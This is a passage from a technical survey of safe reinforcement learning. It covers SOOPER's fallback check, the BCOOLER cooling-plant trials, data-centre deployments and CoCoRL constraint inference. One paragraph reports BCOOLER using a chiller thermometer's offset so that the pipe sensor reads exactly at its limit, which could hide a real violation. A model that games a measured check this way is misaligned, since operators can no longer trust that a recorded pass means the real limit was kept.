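$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \kappa\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big]$$

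The first action in the sum is $a$, and the fallback policy chooses all later actions. The penalty works as it does in SPiDR, except that it is now based on disagreement between networks trained on data from the real machine.

In the theory, a formula sets the weight κ, and its values are very large. For a state with six components, γ = 0.99, β = 2, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the weight is about 6,800. An uncertainty of 0.001 in a single step would then add almost 7 to the predicted cost, and the fallback would be in control nearly all the time. In the experiments, κ is a tunable setting. On a cart-pole swing-up task, higher values kept the cart within its budget more consistently but earned less reward.

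Let $C_t$ be the discounted cost of the episode up to step $t$. The learner's action goes ahead only if

$$C_t + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $d$ is the budget. Otherwise, the fallback takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose a car has a budget of 5, with γ = 0.99 and κ = 2, and has accumulated a cost of 3.2 by step 50. The learner proposes steering between two tyres. The model predicts that the fallback would then finish the drive at a cost of 1.5, with an accumulated uncertainty of 0.4, so $Q$ is 1.5 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.3. The discount factor at step 50 is 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, which makes the total 3.2 + 0.605 × 2.3 = 4.59. This is below 5, so the car steers between the tyres.

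At step 51, the learner proposes passing close to one of the tyres, where the car has little data. The predicted cost is only slightly higher, at 1.6, but the uncertainty is 1.0. This raises $Q$ to 3.6 and the total to 3.2 + 0.599 × 3.6 = 5.36, so the fallback takes over. Without the uncertainty penalty, the total would have been 4.16, and the car would have followed the proposal.

The fallback takes over in time because the car never makes the rejected move. The car is still where the previous move took it, and the check at step 50 already confirmed that the fallback can finish from there within the budget. The proof applies the same argument to every step of the episode. The check also lets the car enter places where the fallback would never take it, as long as the fallback can get it out again.

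### Practising in episodes that end early

The learner does most of its training in the learned simulator. A simulated episode ends where the fallback would take over on the real machine. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the fallback would have collected from that point on.

For example, suppose driving straight at the goal earns 2 before the fallback steps in, and the fallback's slow route would earn another 4. The learner will prefer a curved route that earns 7 without triggering the fallback, because the straight route totals only 6. The learner never has to weigh cost against reward, so SOOPER has no penalty weight to adjust during training and can use standard reinforcement learning methods. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner kept incurring high costs in the pole and race-car tasks, because its practice didn't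 reflect that the fallback would interrupt its plans. With the early endings, it triggered the fallback less and less often.

The imagined reward also includes a bonus for visiting states where σ is large. Without it, the learner might settle for a mediocre route because the model is too uncertain for a better one to pass the check. When the learner visits uncertain states that the check permits, the data it collects shrink the set of plausible models, so the check permits more in later episodes. A very large bonus wastes episodes on exploration, and Wendl and colleagues found that a moderate one worked best.

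After each real episode, SOOPER adds the new data to the old, updates the networks, recalculates $Q$ and continues training the learner. Keeping the old data avoids the waste that Ray and colleagues found in PPO, TRPO and CPO.

### What the theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. The proof assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics lie in the plausible set throughout. It also assumes that the noise is normally distributed and that the dynamics, reward and cost are smooth, with known bounds on how much a small change in state or action can alter them. The fallback must meet the budget under every model that is plausible at the start.

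These conditions are hard to meet. A car that bounces off a tyre violates the smoothness condition, and nobody has proved that an ensemble of neural networks is calibrated. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem for judging whether the method works on real machines. In one test, Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances that don't fit the assumed noise, shifting each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed within its budget in every task.

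The theorem also concerns only the average cost, so it gives a soft limit in Brunke and colleagues' terms. In the example above, random noise could still push the cost of a particular drive over 5. Wendl and colleagues leave to future work limits that hold with high probability in particular states.

A second theorem bounds regret, the reward lost over all episodes by not using the best safe policy from the start. If the dynamics are regular enough to learn quickly, regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Some earlier methods with safety guarantees explore first and pursue the task afterwards, so they guarantee a good policy only at the end.

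### Results in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues first compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks, including Safety Gym navigation, walking and the race car. They used SPiDR to train a fallback policy in a simulator with the wrong physical settings, then let each method continue learning in a second simulator that stood in for reality. An engineer might normally refine a policy with two of the competitors, CRPO and a Lagrangian method, but neither guarantees safety while it learns. The third, SAILR, has its own fallback.

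The team ran every method five times and recorded the highest cost at any point in training, averaged over 128 episodes. SOOPER stayed within the budget in every task, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. The learner still had its fallback in these tests, so the scores don't show how safe it would be alone.

In another test, the team trained the cautious fallback policy on recorded data instead of in a simulator. The data were two million steps from PointGoal1, a version of Safety Gym's Goal task for the Point robot, and the training involved no further interaction. SOOPER then improved on that policy and stayed within the budget. It also did so in the pole task when the policy's only input was small greyscale images.

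The real race car made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The simulator used basic equations of motion and left out the delays in the real car's controls and tracking cameras. Over five separate training runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of the simulator-trained fallback, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. The cost again depended on the force of a collision, so the car may still have touched a tyre.

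### Other ways to stay near what is known

SafeOpt, a safe Bayesian optimisation method that Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a few numbers in a controller instead of training a whole policy. It starts from a setting known to be safe and fits a statistical model to the trial results. It then tries only settings that are safe even under the model's pessimistic predictions, so the safe region grows outwards from the starting point. Wendl and colleagues note that safe Bayesian optimisation has worked on real systems but handles only a few parameters and usually ignores how one step leads to the next.

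Shields and safety layers correct an action just before the robot carries it out. The shield of Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) uses a formal rule and a simplified model of the environment to block any action that could break the rule. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues (2018) learns how an action changes a safety measurement one step later, then makes the smallest correction that keeps the measurement within its limit. A check that looks only one step ahead can catch a danger too late for a fast car that needs several steps to brake, whereas SOOPER's check covers the whole drive the fallback would make.

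ATACOM, by Liu, Tateo and colleagues (2021), redefines the robot's controls so that every movement the learner can choose respects the constraints, instead of correcting actions one by one. This suits a robot arm that must stay above a table, but the engineers have to supply the constraints as differentiable formulas. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that filters on single actions can keep a robot safe but don't directly find the best policy within a constraint.

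SAILR, by Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), is the closest method to SOOPER. It also hands control to a backup policy and teaches the learner to avoid these interventions by ending its episodes when they occur. But SAILR's designer has to choose the reward for such an ending, while SOOPER estimates it from what the backup policy would earn. SAILR's guarantee for the final policy also depends on interventions becoming rare, and Wendl and colleagues object that its theory doesn't establish when this will happen.

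*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces SOOPER's penalty for uncertainty with a direct test. Its method, SBSRL, samples a number of complete dynamics models and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly reduced budget in every one. If the sample is large enough, at least one model will probably be close to the true dynamics. The proof can require a huge sample, nearly ten million models with six state components and plausible values for the other constants. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

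SBSRL also differs in how it explores: it requires each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertainty, rather than adding a bonus to the reward. The requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. In two simulated tasks, SBSRL stayed within its budget throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model exceeded it. On a real race car, SBSRL improved on its starting policy over three runs without exceeding the budget.

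### Testing a policy before it takes over

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, object that SPiDR's guarantee applies to a training procedure and an assumed range of simulators, and doesn't certify the particular policy a team is about to deploy. Their method, Dejavu, tests every new policy on recordings of a safe policy already in use. It gives more weight to recordings whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take, and calculates an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost. The new policy replaces the old one only if this limit is within the budget.

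A bad simulator makes the test harder to pass but no less reliable. Dejavu also spreads the allowed chance of error over an unlimited series of tests. In the experiments, the chance that any deployed policy ever exceeds its budget is at most 10 per cent, including 2.5 per cent for the chance that the first policy was unsafe.

This approach needs a lot of data. If the new policy is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 50 recorded actions, that recording gets a weight of about 9,100 and can outweigh all the others. New policies therefore have to stay close to old ones. In two of the three test tasks, Dejavu was allowed 10 million steps in the environment that stood in for reality, which would take the race car 46 hours of non-stop driving.

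Over 20 runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its permitted error rate. SPiDR was also safe but earned less reward, and Tangri and Calliess had to tune its penalty separately for each task. CPO, which learned directly in the stand-in for reality, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit.

Mestres and colleagues limit the probability that an episode contains any collision, instead of the average cost. They prove that their method, RSGF-RL, stays near this limit after every update if it starts from a safe policy and runs enough episodes. But for a network with 100,000 weights and a tolerance of 0.05, their formula can require more than a billion episodes per update. They trained policies in simulation and transferred them to two robots without further learning. A Unitree G1 humanoid performed whole-body movements, and a small Crazyflie drone flew between waypoints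 without colliding. They acknowledge that the practical version doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also applies only to the environment used for training, so it doesn't cover the sim-to-real gap.

### Where the safe fallback comes from

A critic can object that SOOPER assumes much of what it is supposed to deliver. Someone who already has a safe policy for a dangerous machine has arguably solved the hardest part of the problem and only has to make the machine faster.

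Vignola and colleagues reply that safe exploration without any prior knowledge is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify any first action as safe if every outcome is possible. This seems right, and it means the objection applies to the whole field. Methods differ in how much prior knowledge they need and how hard it is to get. Wendl and colleagues argue that a fallback can be slow and clumsy as long as it is safe, and that a team can train one from a rough simulator or from logs.

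Their results support the first part of this reply. On the real car, the fallback earned only about half as much as SOOPER eventually did. In a harder Safety Gym task, three fallbacks with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal policies. The fallback can even be a hand-written rule. When the team halved the goal's size in PointGoal1, a rule that just braked the robot kept it within budget, although learning was slower than with a trained fallback. Braking works because a stationary robot is safe, but a drone in mid-air needs a more capable fallback.

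The evidence that logs can replace a simulator is weaker. For the real car, Wendl and colleagues trained a second fallback on 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely. But the policy from the simulator was driving the car in those recordings. The experiment shows that a short log from a cautious driver is enough to build a fallback, but it doesn't show where the first cautious driver would come from without a simulator.

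A simulator-trained fallback depends on a good guess at the size of the sim-to-real gap. In the simulated tests, the experimenters created the gap themselves, so they could choose a suitable range of settings. On a new machine, a team that underestimates the gap may get an unsafe fallback, and SOOPER has no other policy to switch to. The team can test the fallback first, but that also takes real trials. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a policy crashes on fewer than one trip in a hundred takes about 300 trips without a crash. That is practical for a toy car, but for larger machines the reply is most convincing where ordinary controllers have already run the equipment safely for years and recorded what they did.

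## Cooling commercial buildings: learning from logs under written limits

The cooling plant of a large building usually has a controller that already runs it safely and a computer that records the sensor readings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used both to train an agent called BCOOLER on two working plants. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management provider Trane Technologies, had no accurate simulator of the plants. Engineers can build a physics model of a building, but the effort is hard to justify for an older building unless it is getting major new equipment anyway.

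In these plants, chillers (large refrigeration machines) cool the water that pumps send around the building. The heat passes into a second loop of water, the condenser loop, and cooling towers release it outdoors. Hand-written rules determine which machines run and their setpoints, which are the target temperatures, pressures or flows. BCOOLER chooses the setpoints in place of the rules, and the machines' own controllers still work to reach them.

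### Google's data centres, 2016 to 2018

BCOOLER's core algorithm resembles one that Google already used to cool its data centres. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings, which operators checked and carried out by hand. The operators found this too much work, so by 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety measures. For example, the system discarded actions in which it had little confidence, and the local controller checked every command against its own limits. Operators could take over at any time, and a breach of the limits triggered a switch to a neutral state. Google also kept the system within a narrow operating range, which gave up some possible savings.

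Energy use per unit of cooling was 12 per cent below its historical level at launch and about 30 per cent below nine months later. This comparison with the past can't separate the new controller's effect from other changes at the sites. Gamble and Gao do not report the number of violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it may have been a form of predictive control. This doubt is mostly about the label, since Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar.

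### Predicting energy use and violations

Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as the water temperature for each chiller and the flow through the condenser loop. Its reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in those five minutes. The operators set 59 limits on its actions and 24 on its observations, which are sensor readings such as the temperature of the water supplied to the building. A program can enforce the action limits exactly by checking each command before sending it, but the agent has to predict whether an action will break an observation limit, because that depends on what the plant does next.

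The team considered penalizing the agent for each violation, but found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people who ran the plants. Instead, they trained neural networks to predict violations separately from energy use. For the 15 minutes after each moment in the logs, the software calculates the plant's average power use, the highest reading of each sensor with an upper limit, and the lowest reading of each sensor with a lower limit. A network learns to predict these 25 numbers from the 50 measurements and 12 settings.

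Each prediction therefore describes the result of one action followed by whatever the controller in the logs did next. SOOPER's check has a similar form. BCOOLER averages the predictions of an ensemble of ten networks, retrained daily on the latest data, and measures their disagreement by the standard deviation.

### Choosing among the permitted actions

At each decision, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that obey all 59 action limits. Most are small changes from the current settings. It then removes every combination that fails this test for any of the observation limits:

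$$\mu_c + \alpha\,\sigma_c \le u$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the predicted reading, $\sigma_c$ is the disagreement about it, $u$ is an upper limit, and α is 1. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45°F (about 7°C). If an action has a predicted maximum of 44.2°F and a disagreement of 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the action passes. If the prediction is 44.6°F and the disagreement is 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F, so the software removes the action, however much energy it would save.

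In 95 per cent of decisions, BCOOLER picks the remaining action with the lowest sum of predicted power and disagreement. In the other 5 per cent, it explores by subtracting the disagreement from the predicted power and choosing at random, with lower scores more likely to be picked. If action A is predicted to use 500 kilowatts with a disagreement of 10, and B is predicted to use 490 with a disagreement of 30, the normal rule picks A, because 510 is less than 520. The exploration rule is more likely to pick B, because 460 is less than 490.

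This is much safer than plain epsilon-greedy exploration because the agent filters the actions before choosing one at random. The agent favors exploring actions whose energy use is uncertain, but uncertainty about a safety limit always counts against an action. At one decision every five minutes, the agent explores about 14 times a day.

### Returning control to the old rules

The building-management system runs its own safety checks on BCOOLER's commands and can change them before they reach the equipment. If BCOOLER breaks a limit by more than a tolerable amount or can't find any permitted action, the old rules automatically take over running the plant. Either the research team or Trane can switch BCOOLER off at any time, but only a person on Trane's side can switch it back on.

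Like SOOPER's check, BCOOLER's filter acts in advance, but if its predictions are wrong, the old rules may not take over until after a violation. This is acceptable only because those rules can usually bring the plant back within its limits.

### What the old logs left out

The old rules had produced less than a year of data. They always reacted to the same conditions in the same way, and many settings hardly changed, so the data had limited variety even though it seems like a good record of expert behaviour.

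Suppose the rules run one pump when a building needs little cooling and two when it needs a lot. Energy use is then high whenever two pumps are running, but we can't tell from the logs how much of it is due to the second pump, because they include no hot days with one pump or cool days with two. A network can predict energy use well from the weather and the demand for cooling, without using the number of pumps.

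Luo and colleagues found that their early networks often ignored the actions in this way. Such a network predicts the same energy use for every action, so it can't be used to choose between them. It also makes the safety filter useless, because the filter then passes or rejects every candidate. Disagreement within the ensemble may not reveal the problem, since all ten networks can make the same mistake.

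Standard measures of prediction error did not reveal the problem, so the team wrote a different kind of test. They took a recorded situation, changed one setting, and compared the change in the network's prediction with the change they expected from engineers' knowledge and the data. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one when demand is low, but less when it is high. The team decided whether to deploy a new network mainly by its average result over a few dozen such relationships.

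To improve the results, the team reduced the 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The networks still couldn't learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team eventually trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the old rules had produced about ten times as much.

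The plant's historical logs therefore only partly replaced a simulator. BCOOLER still had to experiment on the live plant, and the filter and the old rules kept those experiments within reasonable bounds.

### The live experiments

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites. One was a university campus where the plant cooled several buildings, and the other was a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the old rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The team ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

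BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the old rules on the campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. Engineers had tuned the old rules before the trials, so the savings at an average plant might be larger. BCOOLER saved the most in cool weather and when demand was low, because on hot days the machines were close to full capacity, which left fewer choices.

Some of the savings came from running the cooling towers harder to produce colder condenser water. This used more energy in the towers but saved more in the chillers. The old rules had kept the condenser water setpoint fixed, so their logs alone could not have shown the benefit of changing it.

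The safety results are less precise. In one of the trials, BCOOLER met the observation limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. The team had made some limits too tight, and both controllers broke them. Luo and colleagues report that the occupants' comfort was unchanged and mention no damage to equipment. BCOOLER kept learning while it ran the plant, so these results cover safety during learning as well as in use. They suggest that learning made the plant no less safe than before, although violations still occurred.

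The limits were also hard to write down. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed a complete list of rules. Some limits conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action. Others prohibited actions the old rule-based controller took routinely, and the team relaxed them after comparing the two controllers' decisions. CoCoRL, the next case, is designed to infer such limits from safe behaviour instead.

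Written limits also depend on accurate sensors. The shared supply pipe had a temperature limit of 45°F, and one chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the pipe's. BCOOLER learned to set that chiller to 47°F, so that the pipe's thermometer read exactly 45°F. This saved energy and was safe if the pipe's thermometer was correct. If it had been reading too low, the same behaviour would have broken the real limit without any recorded violation.

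### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues came closer to learning from logs alone in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their agent controlled the fans and cold-water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It learned from a fixed set of logs, without a simulator or exploration.

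A network trained this way tends to overrate actions that are missing from the recordings, because no experience corrects the error. Zhan and colleagues therefore penalised the policy for departing from the recorded actions. They also built some physics into their model of the room. It includes a map of which sensors each cooling unit affects, and its predictions forwards and backwards in time have to agree. These additions are meant to keep the model reliable when the policy takes actions slightly different from the recorded ones.

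The data centre's operator first let the agent control 4 of the 11 units in a room, then 6, then all of them. In more than 2,000 hours of operation during 2024, the team observed no temperature violations. Per unit of server energy, the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy than under the old controllers. This figure excludes the chillers that supply the cold water. The agent tended to open the water valves slightly more than the old controllers did, so the saving for the whole cooling system may be somewhat smaller.

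Learning from logs does not by itself guarantee safety. Zhan and colleagues also compared several methods on a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter temperature limit. CQL, a standard method for learning from recorded data, saved energy but did badly on temperature safety, while their own method had no violations.

Other companies prefer to start with a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that a policy learned online could let the servers overheat. The engineering company Yokogawa also built a simulator before its agents took control of a process that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, Yokogawa introduced the agents in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Cook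 (2025) reports that the plant now uses 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5 per cent less power.

Such deployments remain uncommon. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on tests of advanced heating and cooling control in real buildings. Only 11 tested reinforcement learning in commercial buildings. Every reinforcement learning agent in the review had first trained in a simulator, which was often a neural network. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with the algorithms.

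Many of the reported savings are also doubtful. Khabbazi and colleagues judge that 71 per cent of the demonstrations they reviewed used methods that may give unreliable estimates. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) shows how this happens, using a simulated building in winter. A new controller ran a quarter of the building and appeared to cut that part's heating cost by 18 per cent. But its cooler rooms drew heat from neighbouring rooms, and the whole building's heating cost fell by only about 1.5 per cent.

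The BCOOLER trials avoided this problem because they measured the whole chiller plant's energy use. Their results also fit the more reliable tests in commercial buildings, where Khabbazi and colleagues found average energy savings of 15 per cent.

Starting safely is still difficult without a good simulator or useful logs. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning saved 20.9 per cent of the heat pump's energy in a house trial and model predictive control saved 18.1 per cent, with wide margins of error. They estimate that reinforcement learning would take about a third less engineering work to install in another house, but name starting safely as one of its main difficulties.

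### Why errors are affordable in a cooling plant

A learning agent has much more time between decisions in a chiller plant than in a vehicle. SOOPER's race car made 60 decisions a second, while BCOOLER made one every five minutes. A bad setpoint usually changes the water temperature gradually, a thermometer detects the change, and the old rules can correct it. The mistake wastes some electricity or makes a room slightly warm, and the facility managers accepted small violations of the observation limits.

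The task is also small enough to learn from limited data. BCOOLER collected only about 300 examples a day, but each contained 62 numbers, far fewer than a camera image.

Even in this plant, Luo and colleagues let the networks control only settings whose effects the networks could predict 15 minutes ahead. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run. Chillers were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a bad decision about how many to run could have lasting effects. The team also kept BCOOLER from changing the order in which the chillers start, because the effects would take weeks to appear.

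## CoCoRL: inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

Safe driving, like the limits of BCOOLER's cooling plants, is hard to put into written rules. Most people keep a sensible distance from other cars, but few could say exactly how large it should be at each speed. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) replace written rules with examples of safe behaviour. Their method, CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), uses the examples to infer a set of policies that are guaranteed to be safe. It then searches that set, using a simulator, for the policy that does best at a new task.

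The demonstrators share the same safety limits but can have different aims. For example, one driver may be turning left and another right, and one may like to drive faster. Earlier methods required knowing either what each demonstrator wanted or exactly how the environment works, but CoCoRL requires neither.

### The region between safe policies

CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature expectations, which are the average totals of some measurable quantities:

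$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

For a driver, the features could be the seconds per trip spent speeding and the seconds spent too close to another car. The method assumes that every hidden cost is a weighted sum of the features, so each hidden limit has the form $\phi \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \xi$, where the weights φ and the threshold ξ are unknown.

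Suppose that three safe drivers, A, B and C, have provided demonstrations, and a team is considering two new policies, D and E. Ignoring the discount factor, their averages per trip are:

| Policy | Seconds speeding | Seconds too close |
|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | 1 | 1 |
| B (demonstrated) | 7 | 2 |
| C (demonstrated) | 2 | 6 |
| D (new) | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| E (new) | 6 | 5 |

D has the same averages as an agent that drives like A on half of its trips, like B on a quarter and like C on a quarter. If A, B and C all meet a linear limit, D must meet it too, because its total is a weighted average of theirs. For example, A, B and C have totals of 2, 9 and 8 seconds across the two features, and D has 5.25. If the limit on that total is 9 seconds, all four meet it.

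All the weighted averages of the demonstrations form their convex hull, which is a triangle in this example. If $x$ is the seconds of speeding and $y$ the seconds of closeness, the side through B and C lies on the line $4x + 5y = 38$. For E, $4x + 5y = 49$, so E lies outside the triangle and no mixture of the three drivers matches it. E may still be safe. The demonstrations are consistent with limits of 8 seconds of speeding and 7 seconds of closeness, which E meets, but also with the limit $4x + 5y \le 38$, which E violates.

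CoCoRL turns the sides of the hull into constraints, here $4x + 5y \le 38$, $5x - y \ge 4$ and $6y - x \ge 5$. These constraints and the new task's reward define a CMDP, which a standard constrained RL algorithm can solve.

### What the guarantee covers

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in the hull meets all the hidden limits. The demonstrators have to be safe but don't have to be good at their tasks. The hull is also the largest set with this guarantee, because any policy outside it would violate some possible set of limits that all the demonstrations meet.

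This makes the method very cautious. Even a driver who never speeds and never gets too close, at (0, 0), is outside the triangle because $5x - y$ is below 4. The calculation allows for the possibility that either more or less speeding is harmful, although people know that less is safer.

The guarantee is a soft limit because it applies to averages, and it covers only the finished policy. During the search, the agent can try anything in the simulator.

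It also depends on the choice of features. Suppose the features are the share of time spent driving fast and the share of time spent near a school. One demonstrator always drives fast but never near the school, and another spends all its time driving slowly near the school. A new policy spends half its time speeding past the school and the other half driving slowly elsewhere. Its averages are halfway between the two demonstrators', so it is in the hull, although it does what both of them avoided. Adding a third feature, the share of time spent driving fast near the school, would exclude this policy.

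In a small environment, the designers can avoid the problem by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, but more features require more demonstrations. If the demonstrators are optimal and their tasks resemble the new ones, the hull eventually contains an optimal policy for nearly every task. The number of demonstrations needed depends on how many corners the true safe region has. With $n$ limits and $d$ features, this is typically of the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$, which is 16 for four limits and four features and 100,000 for ten of each.

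The team also has to estimate each demonstrator's averages from a limited number of trips, and one trip without a crash reveals little about how often a driver crashes. Lindner and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings of each demonstrator, the resulting policies have a high probability of exceeding the limits by at most a small amount. Halving this amount takes four times as many recordings. They also describe a stricter version that keeps only the policies that would be in the hull under every plausible estimate, but there may be none when the estimates are poor.

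Unsafe demonstrations are a more serious problem. If the real limit is 5 seconds of speeding, driver B breaks it. A policy that drives like B on nine trips out of ten and like A on the tenth speeds for 6.4 seconds on average, and CoCoRL would classify it as safe. Adding demonstrations from careful drivers doesn't help, because new points can only enlarge the hull. Lindner and colleagues say the method's main limitations include its assumption that demonstrations are safe and its need for suitable features.

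If the demonstrators are optimal and their rewards are also linear in the features, CoCoRL can identify some policies as certainly unsafe, such as one at (10, 2). Any reward that makes B at least as good as A and C, and better than one of them, makes (10, 2) better than B, so B's driver would have chosen (10, 2) if it were allowed. E is neither certainly safe nor certainly unsafe, and Lindner and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask for more information about such cases.

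### Grid worlds and a road junction

The first experiments used 10-by-10 grids. The agent earned reward in 20 goal cells, and four hidden constraints restricted how often it could visit 10 other cells. Lindner and colleagues repeated each test with 100 random grids. They compared CoCoRL with imitation learning and with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

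CoCoRL consistently produced safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the three IRL versions learned safe policies, even though one received the demonstrators' true rewards. Imitation matched CoCoRL until the environment changed. During the demonstrations, each of the agent's moves had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and the imitated policies became unsafe when the researchers removed this randomness. The same policy visits different cells when its moves become more reliable, but the limits on those visits stay the same.

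IRL has a basic problem with such limits. In the two-route example from the discussion of Safety Gym, the best policy within the budget takes the risky route A on a quarter of trips. A reward function under which this mixture is optimal has to value both routes equally. But then always taking route A is also optimal, even though it exceeds the budget.

The second set of experiments used highway-env, a two-dimensional driving simulator, in which a car had to cross a four-way junction in traffic. The hidden limits allowed the car to speed in at most 20 per cent of steps, drive too close to others in at most 20 per cent, leave the road in at most 10 per cent, and collide in at most 5 per cent. Computer-generated drivers with various preferences provided the demonstrations.

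CoCoRL's policies were again safe, and with about 200 demonstrations they also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the search sometimes found no policy in the hull, so the car defaulted to stopping before the junction, which earned no reward. The IRL policies usually avoided crashes but often violated the limits on speed and distance.

CoCoRL also learned to drive straight ahead from demonstrations of only left and right turns. Imitation failed because it had no example to copy. When the surrounding drivers became aggressive instead of defensive, CoCoRL stayed safe but imitation did not. Imitation earned more reward than CoCoRL on the original task, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers gave it the demonstrators' exact policies instead of making it learn them.

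The driving test was easier than the problem it represents. Lindner and colleagues built the hull from four features, which recorded whether the car was speeding, too close, in a collision or off the road. These features already covered every kind of unsafe event, so CoCoRL had to learn only how much of each was acceptable. Learning those limits is still useful, since BCOOLER's engineers had trouble setting such numbers, but the test doesn't show that the method can discover a danger nobody has described. The grid worlds are better evidence for that, because their features don't indicate which cells are restricted.

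### Guessing the rule behind a detour

Most research on learning constraints makes the bolder inference that if an expert passes up reward that was easy to get, a constraint must have forbidden it. This approach is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and it usually starts from a known reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it as using expert demonstrations to infer the implicit constraints that the experts follow.

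Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a common procedure by Kim and colleagues, which alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy $\hat\pi$ to earn as much reward as the current constraint allows. The second looks for a new constraint that penalises this policy as much as possible compared with the expert, $\pi_E$:

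$$\hat c = \arg\max_c\; \big[J_c(\hat\pi) - J_c(\pi_E)\big]$$

Suppose the expert drives around a forest. The learner has no constraint yet, so it drives straight through. The second step marks the places the learner visits but the expert avoids, and the learner then tries another way through. This repeats until the learner behaves like the expert.

Different constraints can explain the same demonstration. If the direct route crosses a lawn and then a weak bridge, a ban on either one would account for an expert's detour. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that algorithms usually look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the data. Here, such an algorithm might forbid only the lawn, and a later route could then cross the bridge. CoCoRL would avoid this risk because it permits only what the demonstrations show to be safe.

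The ambiguity is worse if the reward is also unknown, since the driver may just dislike bridges. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that when a safety limit restricts an expert's behaviour, that behaviour no longer determines the reward, even ignoring reward changes that never affect the best policy.

Qadri and colleagues show that the learned constraint may also differ from the original rule. A safe driver never hits a tree and never gets into a position where hitting one is unavoidable. The demonstrations contain neither situation, so the algorithm can't distinguish them and forbids both. They prove that, under ideal conditions, the algorithm forbids exactly the states from which the demonstrator's machine could not avoid failure.

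They tested this with two simulated cars that had to avoid the same round obstacle. One could change its speed and direction much more than the other. From about 200 demonstrations for each, the algorithm learned a larger forbidden area for the clumsier car. Applying that area to the agile car would keep it out of places where it could easily stay safe. But an agent that stays out of the larger area also avoids positions it can't escape from.

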